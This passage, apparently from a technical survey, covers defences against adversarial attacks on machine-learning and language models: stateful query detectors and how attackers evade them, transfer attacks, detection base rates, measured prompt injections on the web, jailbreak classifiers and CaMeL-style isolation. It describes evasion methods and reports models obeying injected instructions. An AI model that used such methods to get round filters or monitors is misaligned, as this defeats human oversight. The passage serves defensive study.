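| Compares a query with | Earlier queries from the same account | Earlier queries from all accounts |
| Response | Closes the account | Rejects the query |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% (CIFAR-10) | 0.37% (ImageNet), 1.74% (video frames) |
| Storage per million queries | About 0.5 GB | 2 GB |
| Delay with a million stored queries | 12 seconds | 4–8 milliseconds |

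The false alarm rates depend heavily on the test pictures. A shuffled set of unrelated photographs contains few near-duplicates, so the 0.1% rate is weak evidence of how often Blacklight would wrongly flag frames from a customer's video. The 1.74% rate comes from a more realistic test, but it excludes 33,227 frames that were identical to others. Blacklight would have flagged those too, although a service could safely answer an exact repeat, since an attacker learns nothing new from getting the same answer again.

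### Later tests

Both detectors did much worse against attacks designed to evade stateful detection. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested Blacklight and two other detectors that reject similar queries. For every combination of detector and dataset, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. The extra queries would typically cost the attacker less than $1, and about $18 in the most expensive case.

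A stricter threshold for Blacklight raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight with a second detector didn't help much either, since one attack succeeded against the pair 95% of the time.

Feng and colleagues defeated the 2019 detector with standard attacks, using between 2 and 21 accounts on average. Chen and colleagues had estimated 97, far more than these attacks needed, mainly because the attacks took only 67 to 1,063 queries. Some of the attacks also used confidence scores, which attackers did not get in the earlier tests.

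Better tuning can't remove the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of methods for comparing queries.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a system that groups requests by meaning and has a second model judge each group. It reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak method from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%, but attacks adapted to the system succeeded up to 100% of the time. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the system let the harmful request through, without checking whether a model would have answered it.

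### Accounts, waiting and honest customers

Comparing queries across all accounts works best when the queries are recognisably alike. Otherwise, the operator has to work out which accounts belong to the same person. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) considers attackers who copy a model by collecting its answers through 50 coordinated accounts, none of which sends more queries than a typical customer. Among 100,000 accounts, those 50 would be 0.05%.

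The problem is worse when each request is harmless by itself. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who divide a forbidden task among accounts that the service can't link. None of the ten defences tested could stop the attacks while blocking at most 1% of honest requests for the same kinds of help and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. The researchers suggest linking identities more reliably or making new accounts costly, but stricter identity checks reduce privacy and exclude some legitimate users.

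Attackers can also wait for Blacklight to clear its records, which it does periodically to save space. If the records were cleared daily and the attacker paused after each rejection until the next reset, the fastest attack in the 2020 tests would have taken 1,092 days. At that rate of about one query a day, an attack that needed only 100 queries might take a little over three months.

Keeping records for longer slows such attackers down but requires holding more customer data. Chen and colleagues warn that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks, which is one reason they store 256 numbers instead of the picture. European data-protection law also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

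Honest customers can also send a series of queries that looks suspicious. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which may show the same empty corridor thousands of times. With language models, many customers ask for similar things, so similarity alone is weak evidence. A system that blocks a group of requests also turns away any honest customer whose request falls into that group.

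Some attackers don't need to send similar queries. Chen and colleagues point out that their own classifier is wrong about 8% of the time, so an attacker who wants any misclassified picture could expect to find one after trying about 13 unrelated pictures.

### Attacks prepared on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker designs an altered input on one model and uses it against another. All the trial and error can take place on the attacker's own computer. The target may receive only one query, so a stateful detector has nothing to compare it with. The developers of both detectors say their methods can't catch such attacks.

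Transfer works because models trained for the same task often share weaknesses, such as the non-robust features described earlier. Vassilev and colleagues cite research by Demontis and colleagues, who found that the success rate depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the attacker's practice model is.

In the 2019 tests by Chen and colleagues, attacks prepared on one CIFAR-10 network made another network give a wrong answer 59% or 74% of the time, depending on the method. They produced the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted only 19% of the time. Both networks had learned from the same pictures, which favoured the attacker.

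In recent studies of commercial models that describe images, the attacker alters one picture so that the model describes a different one the attacker has chosen. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no harder to attack.

Such figures depend heavily on what counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes a test on 1,000 pairs of pictures that counted an attack as successful only if the result scored at least 0.9 for similarity to the target. The best attack succeeded 3.3% of the time on GPT-5.2, 3.8% on GPT-5.4 and 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6. But the average similarity for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.61, so the attack often changed the description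 without matching the target closely. The two studies also used different attacks, so the stricter test may explain only part of the gap in success rates.

The choice of pictures may also affect whether an attack succeeds. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compared successful and failed attacks on 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On every model, the original and target pictures were slightly more alike in the successful attacks, but this doesn't prove that the similarity caused the success. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) cautions that measured rates don't show that every untested model is equally vulnerable, and that updates to a service can change the results.

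An attacker who has several suitable pictures can succeed even if each one is unlikely to work. If each has a 12% chance of working and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. The ten pictures needn't resemble one another, so the operator would still see no suspicious series.

Publicly released models make this preparation easier. Anyone can download one, inspect its parameters and test as many inputs as they like, and the company that runs the eventual target has no record of it. In a small test for *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025), pictures of cats altered to fool the public model Florence-2 also made the commercial model GPT-4V describe the cats as dogs.

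How well an attack transfers depends on the practice model. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the poor transfer of one earlier attack to its reliance on a single small model. When a company builds its product directly on a public model, attackers can practice on a much closer match to the product.

### What query records are still good for

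Keeping records of queries can make attacks more expensive. Chen and colleagues estimated that their most effective attack would cost about $1,500 to complete undetected on one account if the service kept each customer's last 10,000 queries, compared with about $20 if the service had no detector. The later attacks reduced this extra cost to between $1 and $18. That wouldn't deter someone who needs a single fraudulent payment to go through, but a spammer who needs 10,000 different altered pictures could pay up to $180,000 more.

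Defenders can also use records to connect events that seem unimportant on their own. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups related requests about cyberattacks across sessions and accounts. When a request or its group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews the worst examples together and checks whether the evidence comes from one session or several.

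After an attack is discovered, investigators can search the logs for similar inputs and identify the accounts that sent them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends keeping logs from the first prompt through the system's planning to its actions. It also suggests recording how soon people reverse automated actions, because frequent quick reversals may mean someone is exploiting the system.

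How much investigators can learn depends on what the operator kept. Blacklight's hashes can show that two queries were nearly identical, but nobody can reconstruct the pictures from them. Investigators need the original inputs to examine the alteration, but storing those inputs also poses the greatest privacy risk. After a transfer attack, the evidence may be one stored picture among millions, and investigators would need some other reason to look at it.

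## Finding rare attacks in live traffic

A detector could flag the picture when it arrives, which would give investigators a reason to look. But attacks are so rare in most live traffic that even a good detector raises many more false alarms than correct ones. The attacks it misses seldom stand out in anything else the operator measures.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a service receives 10 million inputs a day and 100 of them are attacks. If its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other inputs, it catches 95 attacks a day and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 1,050 is real.

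The same detector would look excellent in a laboratory test. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 legitimate inputs, it would flag 950 attacks and 10 legitimate inputs, so 99% of its alerts would be correct. This result differs from the one in live traffic because attacks make up half of the test set but only one in 100,000 live inputs.

In general, if b is the share of inputs that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

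Db / (Db + F(1 − b))

When attacks are this rare, catching more of them hardly changes the share of alerts that are real attacks. A detector that caught all 100 would still be right only once in about 1,000 alerts. Reducing the false alarm rate helps much more, as the table shows for a detection rate of 95%. The last column assumes a person spends five minutes on each alert.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Alerts that are real | Review time per day |
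|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 8,300 hours |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 106 | 840 hours |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 91 hours |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 in 2 | 16 hours |

For half the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only 95 false alarms a day, or about one for every 105,000 legitimate inputs.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that monitor computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, contrary to the usual view at the time. A later version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, added that a low enough rate may sometimes be unattainable.

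Many of the detectors described earlier have false alarm rates far above this. Feature squeezing had a rate of 4.9% on small photographs, which would mean 490,000 false alarms a day in this example. Blacklight's rate of 0.37% on unrelated photographs would mean 37,000 a day.

Confirming that a detector is good enough also takes a lot of data. A developer who sees no false alarms in 315,000 legitimate inputs can be about 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 1 in 105,000. Live traffic is the obvious source of that many inputs, but about three of every 315,000 would be attacks. A detector that correctly flagged those three would appear to have raised three false alarms.

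A detector whose alerts are mostly false can still be worth using if it acts automatically and attacks cost the operator a lot. Suppose that wrongly refusing a request costs the operator $1 and stopping an attack saves $10,000. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector costs about $100,000 a day and saves $950,000. It would break even if each attack cost about $1,050. The detector is harder to justify when a person has to review every alert, or when a wrongful refusal costs more than $1, as it might if an email provider lost someone's job offer.

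Companies that block phishing sites have mostly preferred to avoid false alarms. According to Draganovic and colleagues, lists of known malicious addresses remain the most popular defence because they almost never block a legitimate site, although they don't catch new phishing sites. Systems based on deep learning can recognise new ones, but their higher false alarm rates have slowed their adoption.

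A second detector can reduce false alarms by checking the first one's alerts. In the example, the second detector would receive 95 attacks among about 100,000 inputs, so attacks would be about 100 times as common as in the original traffic. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would flag 90 attacks and raise 1,000 false alarms. A third such detector would flag 86 attacks and raise 10 false alarms.

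Real detectors rarely make independent mistakes, because an unusual but legitimate input that triggers one often triggers the others. The principle still works well enough for large services to use it. In Facebook's layered spam detection, described earlier, few events reach the last layer, where Apruzzese and colleagues say deep learning is most useful.

### Errors that nobody sees

Operators can't immediately detect attacks by measuring their effect on the model's accuracy, because live inputs arrive without correct answers to compare with the model's. Some answers come later. A customer may dispute a fraudulent card payment weeks after a model approved it, and a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower will repay.

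In other cases, the operator may never learn whether the model was right. A lender won't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If a filter lets a harmful message through, the operator learns of the mistake only if someone reports it, and the sender has no reason to.

Even an operator who knew every correct answer would have trouble detecting the attacks from overall accuracy, because they would barely change it. A model that is right 97% of the time makes 300,000 mistakes on 10 million inputs a day. If 100 attacks succeed on inputs that it would otherwise have got right, it makes 300,100 mistakes, and its accuracy falls from 97% to 96.999%. Chance alone typically moves the daily number of mistakes up or down by about 540, so the extra 100 wouldn't stand out.

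Many operators have people check a random sample instead. A sample of 10,000 inputs a day would include an attack about once every ten days. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack, the operator would need to check about 300,000 inputs, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each.

Checking only the inputs that the model is unsure about finds ordinary mistakes more efficiently, but it can miss attacks, because an attack can make a model confidently wrong. In the tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, the model's wrong answers on altered digits had an average confidence of 97.6%. The phishing detector described earlier has the same weakness. Analysts review only the pages in its middle band, so they don't see a phishing page that the model confidently labels legitimate.

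### Separating attacks from drift

Live inputs also change for innocent reasons, and researchers call this change drift. For example, a bank redesigns its login page, a camera lens gets dirty, or customers start using a new slang word. The model then receives inputs unlike its training data, becomes less confident and makes more mistakes, all of which an attack can also cause.

A malicious input may get past a model even if no one targeted the model's weaknesses. Most of the roughly 9,000 uncertain phishing pages in the study by Apruzzese and colleagues were simply unlike any page in the training set. A criminal who copies a brand's new design may evade a detector trained only on the old one, without knowing that the detector exists.

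The victim loses the same amount of money whether the model fails because of drift or deliberate evasion, but the difference matters to the defender. Retraining the model on recent examples deals with drift until the data changes again, but an attacker will look for a way around the retrained model too.

Operators often monitor drift by comparing recent inputs or scores with those from an earlier period. Suppose a model is normally unsure about 2% of its 10 million daily inputs, or 200,000. That count typically varies by about 440 a day by chance. If 100 of the day's inputs were attacks and all of them produced uncertain scores, the increase would be too small to distinguish from chance. A redesign of one popular website, however, could add thousands of uncertain pages overnight. This monitoring helps operators decide when to retrain, but it will hardly ever reveal a rare attack.

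The pattern of unusual inputs sometimes helps distinguish attacks from drift. Drift often affects many unrelated users at once and starts with an identifiable event, such as a redesign or a software update. Attacks tend to concentrate on inputs where a wrong answer would benefit the attacker, such as requests to change a bank account. But a large fraud campaign can also involve many senders, and a redesign may affect only one bank, so someone usually has to look at the inputs themselves.

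Automatic retraining can make attacks even harder to detect. If the operator uses the model's own answers as training labels, every missed attack enters the training set labeled as legitimate.

### Phishing pages and borrowed faces

By NIST's count, attackers had deliberately altered 100 of the 4,600 uncertain phishing pages, or about 2%. They used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, which Apruzzese and colleagues say people have known about for decades. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* calls simple changes made without knowledge of the model "blind perturbations" and argues they are the most practical attacks on network monitors. Blind perturbations require no test queries, so they don't create the series of similar inputs that a stateful detector checks for.

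The 2% figure covers only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are. It leaves out any altered page that the detector confidently passed. It may also be too low for the uncertain pages, because Apruzzese and colleagues say that after setting aside the pages unlike anything in the training data, they looked closely at a small subset of the rest.

Attackers may also be more skilled than the uncertain pages suggest. The security company gave hundreds of pages from the middle band to Draganovic and colleagues, who judged most of them so poorly made that people would probably suspect something. A more careful forger's page might have scored too low to fall in that band.

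A larger count comes from face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for several US states' workforce agencies. NIST's guide describes people who tried to claim unemployment benefits during the pandemic by wearing masks, showing the camera pictures or videos of someone else, or using deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or videos). ID.me noticed these attempts, but not the fake licences that got past it with the help of wigs and came to light in a criminal case.

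### Prompt injections on the web

Researchers have recently begun to measure prompt injection outside the laboratory. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, because machine-learning detectors would have cost too much to run on so many pages, and then reviewed the matches, partly by hand.

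The search flagged 20,350 pages. Of these, 9,676 contained real injections, or about one page in every 124,000 searched. The false alarms included tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection.

These results closely resemble the invented example. The search wrongly flagged about one page in 112,000, and just under half of the pages it flagged contained real injections. It kept false alarms this rare by looking only for known wording. Nobody knows what share of all injections it found.

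In about 81% of the cases from the crawl, the site's own operator had added the text, often to interfere with software that collects its content, so many of the injections were not attacks on users. The table also includes cases that the researchers found with two search engines for internet-connected devices, bringing the total to 15,387. Some cases have more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
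|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job applicant, or force good reviews | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets | 13 |

About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person looking at the page. Khodayari and colleagues also checked archived copies of the pages from a year earlier, and 66% already contained an injection.

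To test whether the injections worked, the researchers took 100 different ones and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages that contained them. They supplied each page in four formats, making 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received only the page's plain text, in which hidden instructions look the same as visible text.

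Closed-source models followed the injected instructions in 0.6% of trials and mentioned the injection in 25.1%. In most of the trials where they didn't mention it, the attack failed and the user would not have known about it. Six times, a model mentioned the injection and obeyed it anyway. The tests covered only summaries, so they don't measure how often an assistant that can send emails or make payments would obey.

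Google ran a similar search and also had trouble with false alarms, mostly from educational material about prompt injection. It searched 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, excluding social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that after Google's Gemini model and human reviewers removed the false alarms, the remaining results included pranks, helpful guidance for AI systems, attempts to keep those systems away, attempts to improve search rankings, and some malicious attacks. The malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google didn't estimate how common they were on the web as a whole.

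Security companies have found individual attacks with more serious aims:

- Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found hidden instructions in data from its own monitoring. They included the first case the team had seen of someone trying to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.
- Researchers at Forcepoint found ten injections aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing the keys that give software access to online services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*.
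- Researchers at Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports.

By August, criminals were also developing tools for such attacks, according to Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

Most of this evidence comes from people who examined web content, not from users who noticed an assistant misbehaving. Someone who scans a page can read the hidden instruction but can't see what another person's assistant does with it. The company that runs the assistant could see its actions, but has little reason to inspect the page unless one of those actions looks wrong. As a result, attempted attacks are much better documented than successful ones.

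### How many attacks go unrecorded

The number of recorded attacks is the total number of attacks multiplied by the detection rate, and in live traffic the operator usually knows neither the total nor the rate. In late 2020, ID.me would have recorded about 80,000 attempts whether it caught 99% of all attempts and missed about 800, or caught half and missed 80,000.

Changes in the number of detected attacks are equally hard to interpret. The number could rise because there are more attacks or because the detector has improved, and it could fall because attackers have given up or have learned to avoid detection.

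Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a minimum. Their search could miss injections in other languages, in images, in unfamiliar wording or on pages that require a login. It would also miss a site that showed the injected instructions only to AI agents.

Operators can sometimes estimate the total number of attacks by comparing two sources, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again. Suppose a detector flags 200 attacks, users report 100, and 50 appear on both lists. The detector caught half of the attacks that users reported. If it also caught half of all attacks, there were 400 in total, and 150 are on neither list.

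The estimate assumes that the two sources miss attacks independently. If a well-made attack is harder for both the detector and people to recognise, the true total is above 400. The method also fails when the detector blocks everything it flags, because users never see those attacks and the two lists can't overlap.

An operator can also send its own attacks through the system and count how many the detector catches. This gives a true detection rate, but only for attacks the testers thought of.

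### A filter with published costs

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for the filters that protect its Claude models against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of what the model may and may not help with.

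According to Cunningham and colleagues, that system refused 0.38% of live queries and increased computing costs by 23%, which limited its practical use. They tested several replacements, all designed to block help with weapons of mass destruction. The last is the probe-based system described earlier. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it worked on more than five of the testers' eight questions.

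| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

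The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. If the rebuilt first version also added 23% to computation, the final system adds only about 0.8%. Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier, along with using newer models and more efficient software, reduced computation from 150 to 27.8. Replacing the small classifier with a probe for screening reduced it further to 3.5, largely because a probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

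The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the probe doesn't refuse anything itself. On 10 million exchanges, the probe would send about 550,000 to the second classifier, and the system would refuse about 5,000. If 100 of the 10 million exchanges were attacks and the probe caught nearly all of them, about one in 5,500 exchanges sent to the second classifier would be an attack, compared with one in 100,000 overall.

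How much the refusal rate improved depends on which system is the baseline. The final system's rate of 0.05% is much lower than the 0.38% reported for the original system, but only slightly lower than the rebuilt version's 0.073%. It is higher than the rates for the two systems tested in between.

There is less evidence that the final system resists jailbreaks better than the earlier one. Testers found five serious jailbreaks in 569,000 queries to the earlier system and one in 198,000 queries to the final system. At the earlier system's rate, they would expect to find one or two in 198,000 queries, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Experts working outside the paid testing programme also found jailbreaks that worked on most questions against the earlier system, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

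In another test, the researchers ran a probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to get harmful information from a model. They set its threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations from a public collection. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded without the probe flagging them. The attacks were recorded in advance, so the testers couldn't adapt to the probe.

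The 0.05% refusal rate on live traffic comes from a "shadow deployment" in December 2025, in which the system ran alongside the model and recorded what it would have refused. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of those queries were real attacks. If 10 million queries included 100 attacks, the system would refuse about 5,000 queries, and at most one in 50 of those refusals would be correct. That may be acceptable for a filter on weapons that could kill many people, since few honest users ask about them in detail. The trial also gives no detection rate for live attacks, because measuring it would require finding the jailbreaks among the 99.95% of queries that the system did not flag.

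## Defences that do not depend on recognising the attack

If some attacks will always pass unnoticed, a defender can try to make them fail anyway or limit the harm they do. These defences treat every input the same way, so the defender doesn't have to identify the malicious ones. Ordinary users bear most of the burden, because the model makes more mistakes, runs more slowly or completes fewer tasks.

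### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its average loss L, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a training example, y its correct label, x′ an altered version within distance ε, and f_θ the model. *AdaGAT* and other papers call this min-max optimisation, because the attacker maximises the same loss that the developer minimises. The training software repeats three steps:

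1. It takes a batch of labelled examples and attacks the current model, changing each example in small steps that raise the loss while staying within ε.
2. It adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the altered examples, using the original labels.
3. It takes the next batch and attacks the adjusted model.

The attack used in adversarial training only approximates the worst possible one. Several standard methods tested in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) use ten attack steps per batch. Each step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation overall. Training for longer can also make the model less robust. In one run, robust accuracy on new images peaked soon after the size of the updates was first reduced, then fell significantly.

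The most robust models in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison are still much less accurate on ordinary images than the best models trained without attacks.

| Images | Limit per pixel | Robust accuracy of the most robust model | Its ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

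Part of this gap exists because the best ordinary models have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of the same design, the average loss was between 4 and 14 percentage points, depending on the images and the type of change.

Even losing a few points of accuracy matters when attacks are rare. If the CIFAR-10 accuracies held for a service with 10 million inputs a day, 100 of them attacks, the robust model would withstand about 75 of the attacks but make about 590,000 more mistakes than the best ordinary model. That could be worthwhile if a successful attack might kill someone, but it would hardly be worthwhile for a service that sorts holiday photographs.

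The protection also applies mainly to the kind of change used in training. A model trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with a limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel is not trained on changes that turn a single pixel from black to white. Such a change moves a picture a straight-line distance of 1.73, almost as far as the 1.74 from changing every value by 8 steps. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust CIFAR-10 models with three measures of distance and reports failures that a test with only one would miss. A developer can train against several kinds of change, but an attacker may then choose another, such as a sticker.

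### Randomised smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, which a stronger attack may still defeat, randomised smoothing guarantees that no attack will succeed if it changes the input by less than a certain amount. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If an attacker's change is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the altered input look much like those of the original, so the most common answer is hard to change.

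Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change this method can withstand when the noise follows a normal distribution. The certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that a noisy copy gets the most common answer and the second most common. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the average of a normal distribution.

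Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

A change smaller than 1.16 in straight-line distance cannot alter the majority answer. In the worst case, a change of 0.5 would lower the leading answer's probability from 99% to about 91%, and a change of 1.16 would lower it to 50%, where another answer could tie with it.

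The operator doesn't know the true probabilities and has to estimate them from a limited number of copies. The table shows the largest radius that an operator could certify with 99.9% confidence, even if every copy got the same answer:

| Copies | Probability the operator can be confident of | Largest radius (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

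Certifying a radius of 1.16 requires running the model on hundreds of noisy copies of one picture. Adding more noise widens the radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers the probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% against changes with a straight-line distance below 0.5. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 values shifts each value by only about a third of a brightness step. A sticker covers far fewer values but changes them much more. If it covers 1% of the photograph and changes the values there by half their range, the distance is about 19.

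Adding normally distributed noise of equal strength to every pixel certifies a model only against changes limited by their straight-line distance from the original image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify differently shaped sets of changes, as well as several negative results about the method. None of these certificates would cover a prompt injection, which needn't stay close to any original text.

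A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. An attacker who changes a picture by more than the certified radius may get a wrong answer that is just as stable. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of attacks on smoothed classifiers by the certified radius around the altered picture. An operator therefore can't treat a large radius as evidence that an input hasn't been tampered with.

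Formal verification gives a guarantee without random sampling, by calculating the range of outputs that all permitted changes could produce. In the stop-sign model described earlier, changing each pixel by up to 0.01 can lower the score by at most 2, so every picture that scores above 2 is safe from such changes. In a deep network, software can calculate a range for each layer in turn, but the ranges usually become too wide to prove anything useful, and exact calculations take too long for large networks. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had shown any certified defence except smoothing to be feasible on ImageNet.

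### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Developers also train language models to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Newer models often resist well-known attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), with no added defence, a fixed set of prompt injections succeeded 58.6% of the time against GPT-4o-mini but only 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. AutoDojo's own attacks raised the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.8%. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that stopping 99% of attacks is not enough in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

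In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

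1. The privileged model writes a short program from the request alone, which fetches the email, finds the address and sends the reminder.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns an address.
3. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted source.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, it can ask the user for approval.

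If an injection in the email tells the assistant to forward the user's whole inbox, it fails because the program has no step that forwards mail. An injection can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL's policies address this weakness in Willison's original proposal. Neither defence requires the system to recognise the injection.

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, with prompt injections hidden in the data. Tallam and Miller's *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67%, but later tests found lower rates. In the tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The SecureClaw system, which lets the model choose each action after seeing earlier results, completed 59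 (61%) but was slightly worse at blocking attacks.

CaMeL's results depend partly on how well its privileged model writes programs. With one model tested in *MetaPermit* (2026), CaMeL usually retrieved the information it needed but stopped before finishing the user's task. The programs also take time to write, and *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt.

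Security policies block further tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without its policies and 18 with them. With the policies on, it blocked the attack in every attacked run that finished.

### A successor for teams of agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but in many systems one agent now delegates work to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that an injection can get through even if CaMeL protects every agent. In the paper's example, one agent retrieves job applications from a database, and a coordinating agent puts a summary of them into its instructions to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats everything in those instructions as a trusted request. When the database contained an injection, the third agent also emailed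 the applicants' details to an outsider.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. In tests on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The table compares multi-CaMeL with no defence:

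| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
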